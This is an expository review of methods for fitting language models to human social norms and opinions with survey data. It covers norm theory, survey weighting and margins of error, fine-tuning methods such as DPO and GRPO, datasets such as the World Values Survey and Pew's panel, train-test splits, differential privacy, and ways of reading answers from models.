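# Fitting language models to human social norms with survey data

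## Social norms, surveys and language models: what the reader needs to know

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about which behaviour is appropriate in a situation. Most norms are unwritten. A bus passenger who shouts into a phone, for example, usually gets stares rather than a fine. Social scientists have long measured such expectations by asking large samples of people what they find appropriate, value and believe. Researchers have recently begun to put the same questions to large language models, the programs that generate text in assistants such as ChatGPT, and to compare the models' answers with people's. Some also reword a model's instructions or train it to bring its answers closer to those of a population. This work draws on social psychology, survey statistics and machine learning, each with its own vocabulary.

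### What makes something a norm

If a bus passenger dislikes another passenger's phone call, that is a personal opinion, whether or not anyone shares it. The opinion may reflect a value, which is a broad priority such as consideration for strangers or the freedom to do as one pleases. Values often don't settle a particular case. Someone can hold both of these, for example, and still not know what to think about the call. A moral principle, such as never harming others for one's own convenience, binds whoever accepts it, even if everyone else on the bus ignores it.

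A norm depends on what people believe about each other. *Social Norms* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm on condition that they believe enough others follow it and enough others expect them to. Without those expectations, the norm disappears, though people may value consideration as much as before. In a second account in the same entry, by Brennan and colleagues, a norm requires that a significant share of the group hold the relevant attitude and that a significant share know the others hold it. On either account, private opinions alone do not make a norm, which is a problem for this field because surveys mostly collect private opinions.

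Norms also depend more on the situation than on the behaviour itself. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), which summarises a survey in 90 societies, reports that people around the world find it inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but appropriate while walking down the street. Appropriateness varied more between situations than between cultures. The conditions can be very specific. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of small talk on Danish public transport, which people generally avoid but find perfectly fine when the train is late.

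*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain five regularities of social norms: they depend on context, their content is largely arbitrary, people follow them mostly by habit, they can change fast, and sanctions (anything from prison to a frown) keep them in place. It also distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state in words, from implicit ones, such as how far apart to stand in conversation. Rating scales can help measure implicit norms because respondents can judge a case without stating the rule behind it.

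### Doing, approving, and guessing what others approve of

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what people commonly approve of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) introduced the terms and showed in a hospital parking garage that the two can differ. The experimenters left a handbill on the windscreen of each of 139 visitors and watched who threw it on the ground. When they had scattered rubbish on the floor beforehand, 41% of visitors littered, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. General disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both cases, but the visible evidence of what other people do was different. The gap widened to 54% against 6% in trials where an accomplice dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the state of the floor.

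Phone use is a similar case. Rainie and Zickuhr (2015), in *Americans’ Views on Mobile Etiquette*, a report for the Pew Research Center, found that 89% of American mobile phone owners had used their phone at their most recent social gathering. Yet 82% of adults thought that phone use at gatherings hurts the conversation at least occasionally. A model that has learned what people do at dinner would give a guest different advice from one that has learned what people approve of.

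The wording of the question determines which of these a survey measures. "Do you approve?" asks for the respondent's own attitude, while "What do others think?" asks for a belief about other people, which can be badly wrong. In a 1972 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord in the sample was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. "Is this appropriate?" is ambiguous because some respondents will give a personal view and others will report the local rule, and researchers can't tell from the answer alone which one they have.

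The economists Krupka and Weber addressed this problem in 2013. They asked participants to rate how socially appropriate various actions were and paid them for matching the most common rating that others gave. This gives participants with eccentric views a reason to report the shared rule instead. Large surveys rarely pay people to match others' answers. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, which used the plain appropriateness question and took the average answer in each society as its norm. Respondents answered separate questions about related ideas, rating how common a behaviour is, judging whether abortion and divorce are wrong, and choosing between values in dilemmas such as causing pain to someone or being disloyal to kin.

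### How a survey produces a number

Pew's researchers asked whether it is "generally okay or not okay for people to use their cellphones" in eight situations, and 3,217 people replied in May and June 2014. From the replies, Pew estimated that 75% of American adults think it is generally OK on public transport. Getting from the respondents' answers to an estimate for all American adults takes several steps.

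The first is the sample. Early that year, Pew telephoned random American numbers, with a response rate of 10.6%, and invited nearly all of the people it interviewed to join a standing panel. About 54% agreed. In June, about 61% of the panel members it approached replied. Multiplying the three rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3.5%. The initial draw was random, but the people who remained had chosen to take part and may differ from those who did not.

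Weighting corrects part of the error. Suppose a population is half young and half old, and that 90% of the young and 54% of the old accept phones on buses (Pew's actual figures for people aged 18 to 29 and those 65 and over). The true share is then 72%. If only a quarter of the respondents are young, the raw result is 63%. Counting each young respondent twice and each old respondent as two thirds brings it back to 72%. Pew weighted for sex, age, education, race, region, party affiliation and several other traits at once. But weighting can't help if the young people who answer surveys think differently about phones from the young people who don't.

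Surveys also have sampling error, because chance determines who ends up in the sample. For a share $p$ among $n$ randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With Pew's 3,217 respondents and an even split, this gives 1.7 percentage points. Pew reports 2.2 because its respondents are weighted unequally, which makes the sample about as precise as one of 2,000 equally weighted people. The margin is much larger for small groups. In the 90-society survey, an average of only 54 people per society rated each behaviour in each situation, and a percentage from 54 people would have a margin of about 13 points.

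Some panel members skip a question. Only about 1% did so when asked about public transport, but refusals can be numerous on more sensitive subjects. The analyst must then decide whether to drop the refusals or count them as an answer.

The answer scale also matters. Pew offered two options, while Eriksson and colleagues offered six, from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which they recoded to run from −2.5 to 2.5. An average near zero on this scale can mean that everyone is lukewarm, or that half the country strongly objects and the other half sees no problem. Respondents also have to understand the question in the same way. Rainie and Zickuhr point out that they never defined "using a cellphone", so some people probably pictured a silent text message and others a loud call. The 75% is therefore not, strictly, a measure of what Americans think of *talking* on the phone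 on a bus.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a survey question with lettered options, researchers can skip the picking and read off the probability of each letter. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, and its worked example includes "refused" as an option. If a model gives "generally OK" a probability of 0.9 and "not OK" a probability of 0.1, researchers can compare those numbers directly with Pew's 75% and 25%.

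These probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The methods below train the model further, changing its internal numbers so that some outputs become more likely.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with the desired answers, which raises the probability of those answers. The desired answer can be a single response ("generally OK") or, as with Suh and colleagues, the full distribution of responses in a group.

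A reward is a numerical score for a model's output. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers need a scoring rule but don't have to write ideal answers. With survey data, the score might be the negative of the distance between the model's rating and people's average rating, so that an exact match scores 0 and any other rating scores lower.

No one can write a scoring rule for many qualities, such as tact, so developers show people two outputs, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to assign scores that predict these choices. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability that people prefer A is 73%. The people who compare the outputs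 are also a sample, which is seldom representative.

DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, learns from the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ a constant that governs how far the two may drift apart. In words, the preferred answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one, compared with where both began. Survey data supply such pairs readily: the answer most of a group gave, set against one that few gave.

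GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the rest. In an invented example, people give a phone call on a bus an average rating of 4 on a six-point scale, and four sampled outputs rate it 3, 4, 4 and 6. If the reward is minus the distance from people's average, the outputs get −1, 0, 0 and −2, with a mean of −0.75. GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, giving about −0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and −1.5. Training then makes the two 4s more likely, the 3 slightly less likely and the 6 much less likely.

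### A short history

The models in this history are long out of date, but people still use the datasets and argue about them. Around 2020, researchers paid crowd workers to label short descriptions of behaviour, hoping to give machines some social sense. Social Chemistry 101 (2020) contained 292,000 labelled statements about everyday situations, and ETHICS (2020) sorted statements into acceptable and unacceptable. Delphi (2021), a model trained on datasets like these, output a judgement on any act a user typed in, and it soon attracted criticism.

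One of Delphi's weaknesses was its handling of context. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) notes that Delphi treated yelling as inappropriate, although it is acceptable on a roller coaster. The 155,000 norms collected for *NORMBANK* therefore include the setting and the person's role. For example, a customer in a café may drink coffee, but a barista working there may not. When other raters checked the labels, they judged only about half fully correct by majority vote. *NORMBANK* attributes the disagreement to differences between the annotators, all located in the United States. One of them, for example, knew a Cambodian New Year custom that another did not.

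If labels depend on who does the labelling, it makes sense to ask a properly drawn sample. In 2023 two collections of opinion polls became standard tests. OpinionQA took about 500 questions from the same Pew panel that had answered the phone question. GlobalOpinionQA drew on Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values and beliefs in many countries. Researchers now knew which populations the answers came from, but the subject matter had moved away from norms in the strict sense, since OpinionQA deals with contentious topics such as firearms. Researchers also began training models on survey answers, with a few experiments in 2023 and direct fine-tuning on the World Values Survey from 2024. In 2025 Suh and colleagues released a set of 3,362 questions for this kind of training.

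### Why anyone wants this

The most obvious use is an assistant that judges social situations well. It could tell a user whether to take a call at a restaurant table, or avoid making inappropriate jokes itself. Models may already be good at this for a single well-documented society. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) cites a US study in which language models estimated everyday norms more accurately than most human participants did.

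An assistant that serves many cultures needs to capture how norms differ between societies. The same authors found that four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google understated these differences. When prompted to predict the average survey answer, the models made societies look less than half as different as the survey measured. They also understated the differences when asked directly how appropriate the behaviour is in that society. A high overall score can hide this error. Situations affect the answers more than cultures do, so a model that distinguished funerals from parties but gave identical answers for all 90 societies would still agree with the survey quite well.

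A third group of users wants simulated respondents for research. Suh and colleagues propose using them to pilot a questionnaire before the real survey, not to replace human participants. For this purpose the minority's answers matter as much as the majority's, and matching the distribution of answers can conflict with matching individual answers. In the bus example, 75% are in favour and 25% against. A model that answers "generally OK" for every respondent agrees with 75% of individuals but leaves out the minority view. If the model instead answers at random in the ratio 75 to 25, it reproduces the population's distribution perfectly but agrees with only 62.5% of individuals ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that, in practice, such changes can worsen the fit to the overall distribution. Anyone fitting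 a model to survey data therefore has to decide first whether to aim at the average answer, the spread of answers or the individual respondent.

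## Choosing the target and the survey data

Suppose 60% of a country's adults approve of taking a phone call on the bus and 40% disapprove. If researchers want a model to match the consensus, defined here as the most common judgement, a perfect model always answers "approve". If they want it to match the distribution, it gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "disapprove" 0.4. If they want it to predict individuals, it has to give each person's own answer.

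A model that is right about every individual is also right about the distribution and the majority, but a model can be right about both of those and still be wrong about most individuals. For example, if 60 of 100 people approve and 40 disapprove, a model could answer "approve" for all 40 who disapprove and "disapprove" for 40 of the 60 who approve. Its answers would match the 60 to 40 split but be wrong for 80 of the 100 people.

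A model usually has only a short demographic profile to work from, and people with the same profile disagree. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, point out that this limits how accurately a model can predict individuals' answers. If the split is the same in every group, as with Pew's 75–25 split, the majority answer matches the most individuals, so a model that predicts individuals' answers from too little information tends towards the majority answer.

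There is a good case for the consensus target when the question is about a norm. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, argue that someone who rates how appropriate a behaviour is mostly reports a perceived shared standard, not a personal preference. Each rating is then a noisy estimate of the same thing, and averaging removes the noise. The American ratings they use fit this view fairly well. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, who collected them, found that average ratings of 37 behaviours correlated at 0.97 or higher between men and women, older and younger people, graduates and non-graduates, and liberals and conservatives. (A correlation ignores differences in level, so one group could still be stricter across the board.)

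The argument is weaker for a question that splits respondents 60 to 40. There may be no shared rule, or two groups may each have their own, in which case the average describes a standard that nobody holds. On gun control or abortion, the researcher wants to study the disagreement itself, so the distribution of answers is the natural target.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object to averages more generally. Training on human preferences usually fits a model to an average person, they argue, and so treats the variation between people as noise. They define three alternatives:

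- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable. Asked about the bus, the model would explain that many people see no harm in a call and many others find it rude.
- A steerable model takes on a perspective when told to. Asked to answer as a pensioner, it would give a view that pensioners hold.
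- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population does, so it would approve of the call in about 60 runs out of 100.

The distribution target is the last of these. Researchers often combine it with steering by naming a group in the prompt and comparing the model's probabilities with that group's answers. An individual target is an extreme case of steering, in which the description fits only one person. Survey data are less useful for training Overton pluralism, which needs long answers, but Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a poll could define the Overton window by treating every answer above a minimum level of support as reasonable. "Disapprove", with 40% support, would surely qualify.

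The same paper lists drawbacks to each alternative. Presenting every view can create a false balance, steering by broad categories can produce stereotypes, and a model that matches a distribution will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. The paper also describes randomness as unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. This seems decisive for an assistant giving advice, because a passenger who asks whether to take the call isn't helped by a reply that changes four times in ten. A researcher simulating a survey, though, needs the random reply.

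Matching a distribution also requires choosing a population, and Sorensen and colleagues doubt that there is an obvious one for a general product like ChatGPT. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps their three objectives and adds a separate choice of target population, which can be the whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

### What the datasets contain

Two of the main datasets cover everyday norms, and both pair behaviours with situations. In the 90-society survey, Eriksson and colleagues combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, flirting and eating, with 10 situations, such as a funeral and a job interview. The US study combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, making 555 pairs, and also had 555 participants. Each participant rated 10 behaviours in 5 situations on a scale from 0 to 9. Complete answers would have given 50 ratings per pair, but Strimling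 and colleagues report about 40, with a median standard error of 0.32 points. That is precise enough for an average, but 40 ratings across ten possible answers are too few to estimate the distribution of answers well. The 90-society survey has the same problem for some pairs, because the number of ratings per pair within a society ranges from 1 to 217.

The general social surveys can be used to estimate how answers are distributed, but few of their questions are about etiquette. The World Values Survey (WVS) covers politics, religion, gender roles and trust. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) removes questions about facts and personal experience from the survey's latest wave, which leaves 144 opinion questions. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) runs modules that each cover a single theme, and *Necessary for What?*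 (2026) uses its 2023 module on national identity and citizenship. The General Social Survey (GSS) has surveyed American adults since 1972, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses the file that combines all its years.

Two collections come mainly from the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing panel of US adults. OpinionQA concentrates on questions where groups disagree strongly, so it is a good test of whether a model can tell groups apart, but as training data it exaggerates how divided the country is compared with a random set of questions. Published counts of its questions range from about 500 in Suh and colleagues to about 1,500 in Kolluri and colleagues, so two papers that report results on OpinionQA may not have used the same test.

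Suh and colleagues built SubPOP for training, using 3,229 questions from later Pew surveys, and added 133 GSS questions for testing. They left out questions with more than ten options and questions that depend on an earlier answer. The dataset contains only the share of each group that chose each answer, so it can't be used to fit a model to individuals' answers.

Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210 from experiments in Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, an American programme that uses nationally representative samples. They had an AI agent convert each experiment into a common format. Participants in an experiment see different texts before they answer the same question, so researchers can test whether a model predicts the effect of a text, which an ordinary survey does not allow.

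| Dataset | People and dates | Content | Target it supports best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday norms, 90 societies | 25,422 people, 2023–24 | 150 behaviour–situation pairs | Consensus in each society |
| Everyday norms, US | 555 people, January 2023 | 555 behaviour–situation pairs | Consensus |
| WVS, wave 7 | 66 countries, over 1,000 people in each, from 2017 | About 290 questions | Distribution by country or large group; individual |
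| ISSP, 2023 module | 1,513 people in the US sample | National identity and citizenship | Distribution; individual |
| GSS | 74,485 people with full demographics, 1972–2024 | Social and political attitudes | Distribution, including change over time; individual |
| OpinionQA | Pew panel | About 500 or 1,500 questions | Distribution by group; individual |
| SubPOP | Pew panel and GSS | 3,362 questions, 22 groups | Distribution by group |
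| SocSci210 | 400,491 people, 210 experiments | 2.9 million responses | Individual; distribution in each experimental condition |

### Building a cell

A distribution target needs cells. A cell is one question combined with one group, such as the bus question among women over 65. The share of the cell that gives answer $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is respondent $i$'s answer and $w_i$ the respondent's survey weight. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses the weights that come with the WVS. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) counts everyone equally, as do Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*. Ma and colleagues acknowledge what follows from this, that their targets describe the people in Pew's panel and not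 the US population.

These three papers drop refusals before computing the shares, whereas Suh and colleagues keep "refused" as an answer. If half of a group refuses the bus question and the rest split 60 to 40, dropping refusals gives 60% approval and keeping them gives 30%. Ma and colleagues discard a cell when more than half of the group refuses. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting* reports the missing answers separately, so readers can at least see how much of the group the distribution leaves out.

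Researchers also have to set a minimum cell size. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, accept as few as 10 respondents, while Ma and colleagues require 50. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) excludes groups with fewer than 30 members, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* sets the minimum at 60, and *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) sets it at 100. These minimums have the following consequences for a group in which 60% truly approve, assuming random sampling.

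| Respondents in the cell | 95% margin of error | Chance that disapprovers outnumber approvers in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points | 17% |
| 30 | 18 points | 10% |
| 50 | 14 points | 6% |
| 60 | 12 points | 4% |
| 100 | 10 points | 2% |

With ten respondents per cell, about one cell in six would have the wrong majority. This matters for *ACE-Align* because part of its training pushes the model towards the most common answer in each cell.

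Luo and colleagues accept such small cells because they use full intersections, groups defined by every attribute at once. Their method compares two profiles that differ in a single attribute, such as a rural and an urban German man, both married and college-educated. With four two-valued attributes, each country has 16 profiles, and a sample of about a thousand is barely enough to fill them. Ma and colleagues use overlapping groups instead, because they have 12 attributes. Even with two values each, these would give 4,096 profiles, most of them nearly empty. In their overlapping groups, a Republican woman from the South counts once among Republicans, once among women and once among Southerners.

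Overlapping groups, such as women and young people, can hide real differences. Suppose that 80% of young women and old men approve of the phone call, but only 40% of young men and old women do, and that the four groups are equally large. Approval is then 60% among the young, the old, women and men alike. A model trained on those averages would learn that age and sex make no difference. Groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, are a reasonable compromise where the sample is large enough.

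The cutoffs used to define a group matter too. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) counts people as liberal if they place themselves at 1, 2 or 3 on a ten-point political scale and as conservative at 8, 9 or 10. This excludes everyone from 4 to 7, so the two groups probably look further apart than they would if the scale were split in the middle.

A random sample of respondents tends to include too few people from the smaller groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) avoids this by choosing about 100 respondents per question to cover the groups it compares, which are combinations of education and race in the GSS and countries in the WVS.

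### What to hold back for testing

A model can score well by remembering the answers it trained on, so researchers hold out some of the data for testing. Their choice of which data to hold out determines what the score measures.

Splitting by respondent tests the model on new people but the same questions. This is a fair test of individual prediction but a weak test for distributions, because the training respondents' answers already show roughly how the population answers each question. Ma and colleagues assign 80% of panel members to training and keep each person on the same side of the split in both surveys they use, so nobody appears in training through one survey and in the test through the other. However, they compute the human distributions for this test from all respondents, including those in the training set.

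Splitting the data by question tests whether the model can predict opinions on questions it has not seen. Near-duplicate questions in the training and test sets can spoil this test. Suh and colleagues compared the wording of training and test questions numerically, inspected the closest pairs by hand, and chose a similarity threshold that caught all the questions with the same meaning. The number of questions also limits how much a result can show. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tests 10,000 predictions, but on only six WVS questions in 12 countries. It sensibly computes its uncertainty by resampling the 71 combinations of country and question instead of treating the predictions as independent, but six other questions might still have given a different result.

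Training on one survey and testing on another changes the organisation running the survey, the question style and usually the respondents. Suh and colleagues train on Pew and test on the GSS. Luo and colleagues train on the WVS and test on the ISSP in 11 countries. The ISSP lacks comparable coverage of their three African countries, so for those they test on a held-back fifth of the WVS, which is probably an easier test. As a check, they also run the WVS test for the other countries.

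Leaving out whole countries would be the most demanding split, because it would test whether a model can describe a society that has no survey data. Suh and colleagues do something similar within the US by testing on groups whose separate answer distributions are missing from the training data, such as people over 65. The training data still reflects some of these groups' answers, though, because people over 65 are counted in the distributions for men, women, Southerners and Democrats.

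SocSci210 can be split by participant, experiment, experimental condition or outcome question. The choice of split considerably changes the measured improvement. Kolluri and colleagues report that training improved the match with people's answers by 26% on entirely new experiments, and by 71% on new conditions of experiments the model had partly seen.

### How survey data can mislead

Much of the norm data comes from people who were easy to reach online. In the 90-society survey, the average age was 27 and at least 55% of participants were students. Eriksson and colleagues compared their samples with representative surveys and found that the two sets of society scores correlated at 0.72 for attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce, and at 0.81 for religious belief. The samples therefore rank societies roughly correctly, but they could still be too liberal everywhere. Many participants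 were also inattentive. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 passed the attention checks, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. The main results on how norms differ between societies were similar with and without the people who failed.

Small online surveys are riskier. *LKValues* (2026), a dataset of Sri Lankan values, aimed for 385 respondents, the standard sample size for a margin of error of 5 points. That margin assumes a random sample and applies only to the country as a whole. Even with random sampling, the margin for the dataset's 162 Sinhalese respondents would be about 8 points, and it would be larger for the other groups, which have fewer respondents.

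Translation can change a question. The WVS requires a version in every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. According to Liu and colleagues, countries reuse their earlier translations for repeated questions, which keeps results comparable over time but presumably also preserves old mistakes. Turning questions into prompts for a model can change them too. Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o make small changes to Pew's wording for this purpose, so the model sometimes answers a slightly different question from the one people answered. Some countries' surveys also omit questions. The survey in Saudi Arabia left out questions about kissing, and the one in Kuwait left out questions about kissing and flirting.

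People also use answer scales differently. If respondents in one country avoid the word "extremely", their norms will look weak even if they feel as strongly as anyone else. Statisticians check for this by testing measurement invariance, which holds when people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers wherever they live. Eriksson and colleagues ran such a test on their moral values scale. The questions were related to one another in the same way across societies, but some were biased in some places, so they advise caution in comparing scores. They report no such test for the appropriateness ratings. Comparisons between situations within one society mostly avoid this problem. It matters more for the claim that one society is more permissive overall, because a habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same result.

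Norms also change between surveys. Eriksson and colleagues compared their 2023 US ratings with those from a 1974 study by Price and Bouffard. Most of the 14 behaviours in both studies had become less acceptable, fighting and arguing most of all. The drop tended to be largest for behaviours that disturb bystanders by being loud or aggressive or by taking up space. But the comparison covers only 14 behaviours, and the 1974 participants were all students. Eriksson and colleagues respond that demographic groups today rate behaviours very similarly. This makes the student sample a less likely explanation for the pattern, but students in 1974 may still have been less strict than other adults at the time.

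The global comparison covers 12 behaviours in 10 situations, with ratings from 2000–2003 and 2023–24. In 22 societies, Eriksson and colleagues found that the average rating on the six-point scale rose by 0.56 for crying and 0.48 for listening to music on headphones, and fell by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies. But these changes are about half a point or less over twenty years, and most behaviours that were inappropriate then still are. Two points in time are not enough to tell whether the changes were gradual or recent.

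A norm dataset a few years old is therefore still usable for everyday behaviour. I would not assume the same for political opinions.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* notes that the WVS publishes a new wave only every five to ten years. Models in papers from late 2026 are still trained on answers from the wave that began in 2017. Including older waves also leaves fewer shared questions. Liu and colleagues found 75 opinion questions common to the last three waves, but only 48 common to the last four.

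Published results can end up in a model's training text. The average ratings of the 37 American behaviours have been in an open-access article since October 2023, with the full data in a public repository. Strimling and colleagues tested models on these data in 2025, so some of the high accuracy they report could come from recall. The models seem unlikely to have memorised all the ratings, since GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0 and the human average was 7.7, but partial recall is harder to rule out. The safest test uses answers that researchers collected after the model's training data ended and have not yet published.

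### Privacy

Survey answers about religion, politics and sex are sensitive even without names attached. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (October 2026), Qi, Wang and Wang fine-tuned a model on the average WVS answers of different regions. They showed that an attacker with access to the model's internal numbers had a good chance of telling which region a set of answers came from, though the attack did not identify individual people.

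Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about its data. In the version that Qi and colleagues use, two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are identical except for one label, the answer that the model learns to predict. A training procedure $M$ has $\epsilon$-label differential privacy if, for any set of possible trained models $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O]$$

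Changing one label can then make any result at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely. This factor is 2.7 when $\epsilon$ is 1, 148 when it is 5, and almost nine million when it is 16, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger protection.

Qi and colleagues compared three ways of adding the necessary randomness. Randomised response sometimes replaces the true label with another option. With four options, it keeps the true label 48% of the time at $\epsilon = 1$ and 98% at $\epsilon = 5$. The exponential mechanism draws the label at random, with a higher probability for answers that more respondents gave. DP-SGD leaves the labels unchanged. In each training step, it limits how much any one example can change the model and adds noise to the update.

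For the main experiment they took 94 WVS questions, had a language model reword each one 20 times, and trained models to predict the median human answer. All versions of a question stayed on the same side of the split, so the 380 test items represent only 19 different questions. They measured the error as the distance between the predicted and the true answer, divided by the length of the scale. These are the best results for the model Qwen3.5-9B:

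| Method | Error | $\epsilon$ at the best result |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0917 | – |
| Randomised response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | about 513 |

On a ten-point scale, DP-SGD raises the average error from about 0.8 points to 1.3. Randomised response gives a slightly lower error, but this is probably luck. At $\epsilon = 16$, the chance of changing a four-option label is less than one in a million, so the model almost certainly trained on the original labels.

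A second experiment gives a better idea of how much randomised response weakens training. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers sampled from GlobalOpinionQA and measured how similar its answer distributions were to people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy. With randomised response it was 0.836 at $\epsilon = 5$ and 0.748 at $\epsilon = 1$. The stronger privacy setting, $\epsilon = 1$, lost about 60% of the benefit of training, while $\epsilon = 5$ lost very little but allows that factor of 148.

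The guarantee also covers only a single label, not a whole person. Qi and colleagues note that protecting a whole respondent multiplies $\epsilon$ by the number of questions, so 94 questions at $\epsilon = 1$ give a total of 94, which offers no meaningful protection. This may matter little in a national sample, where one person in a thousand rarely shifts a median. It matters more in a cell of ten people who share a country, gender, education, type of residence and marital status, because each person accounts for a tenth of the distribution the model learns.

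## Getting an answer from the model and scoring it against people

A language model writes text rather than ticking a box as a survey respondent does, so researchers first have to decide what counts as its answer. This decision can change the result considerably.

### Ways to get an answer

Researchers can read the probability of each option directly from the model, as Suh and colleagues do with lettered options. If the options have no letters, they can use the probability of the first token of each option's text. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compare eight ways of getting answers. For a question about the 2016 US election, they add up the probabilities of tokens such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru" to get the probability of the answer "Donald Trump".

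Reading answers from token probabilities can go wrong in several ways. A model that tends to begin with "My answer is" gives most of its probability to "My", and the little left for the options may not mean much. OpenAI's service reports only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely option can be missing. On a ten-point scale, the number 10 may take two tokens, and Ma and colleagues had to leave such answers out when they trained a model this way. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by restricting the output to valid options, or by writing "My answer is" themselves and reading the probabilities of the next token.

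A second way is to let the model answer many times and count the answers. Ma and colleagues draw eight answers for each respondent and question. The spread of these answers depends on the temperature, a software setting that controls how random the output is. If the model gives option $k$ the probability $p_k$, then at temperature $T$ the software picks it with probability

$$\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

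Suppose a model gives "generally OK" a probability of 0.9 on the bus question. At temperature 1, 90% of the sampled answers will be "generally OK". As the temperature approaches 0, this rises to 100%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 75%, which is Pew's figure. A good match can therefore come from a lucky choice of temperature, so a paper's results are hard to interpret if it doesn't report the temperature.

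Researchers can also ask the model for the whole distribution, with a question such as "What percentage of American adults would choose each option?" The answer is usually called a verbalised distribution. If the target is a consensus, they can ask for the average alone, as Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling did with everyday norms. With either question, the model forecasts people's answers instead of playing a respondent. In *Position*, a paper in favour of simulating research participants, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) expect forecasting to become more common as developers train models more heavily to be assistants, because an assistant's tendency to please users distorts its role-play. The evidence they review is mixed. One comparison found that verbalised distributions worked best and token probabilities worst, though none of the methods did well. Another study found that directly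 requested distributions were "wildly inaccurate".

Finally, the model can answer in its own words, and a person or another model can sort the text into the survey's options. This is closest to how people use an assistant, and a model's free text often doesn't match the option it picks from a list. But it takes more computation, and the sorting adds errors.

### Which method works best

Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million answers with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, with two of the Qwen models counted twice, once with reasoning and once without. The questions covered voting in the 2016 US election and the German elections of 2017 and 2025, plus seven Pew questions about social and cultural change. Each time, the model received a short profile of a real respondent and predicted that person's answer.

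The study scored individual predictions with the macro F1 score. For each option, F1 combines the share of the model's picks that were right with the share of people choosing that option whom the model correctly identified. Macro F1 averages these scores over the options, so a small party counts as much as a large one, and a model that always names the largest party scores badly. For groups, the researchers pooled the predictions and measured how far the resulting distribution was from the distribution of people's answers.

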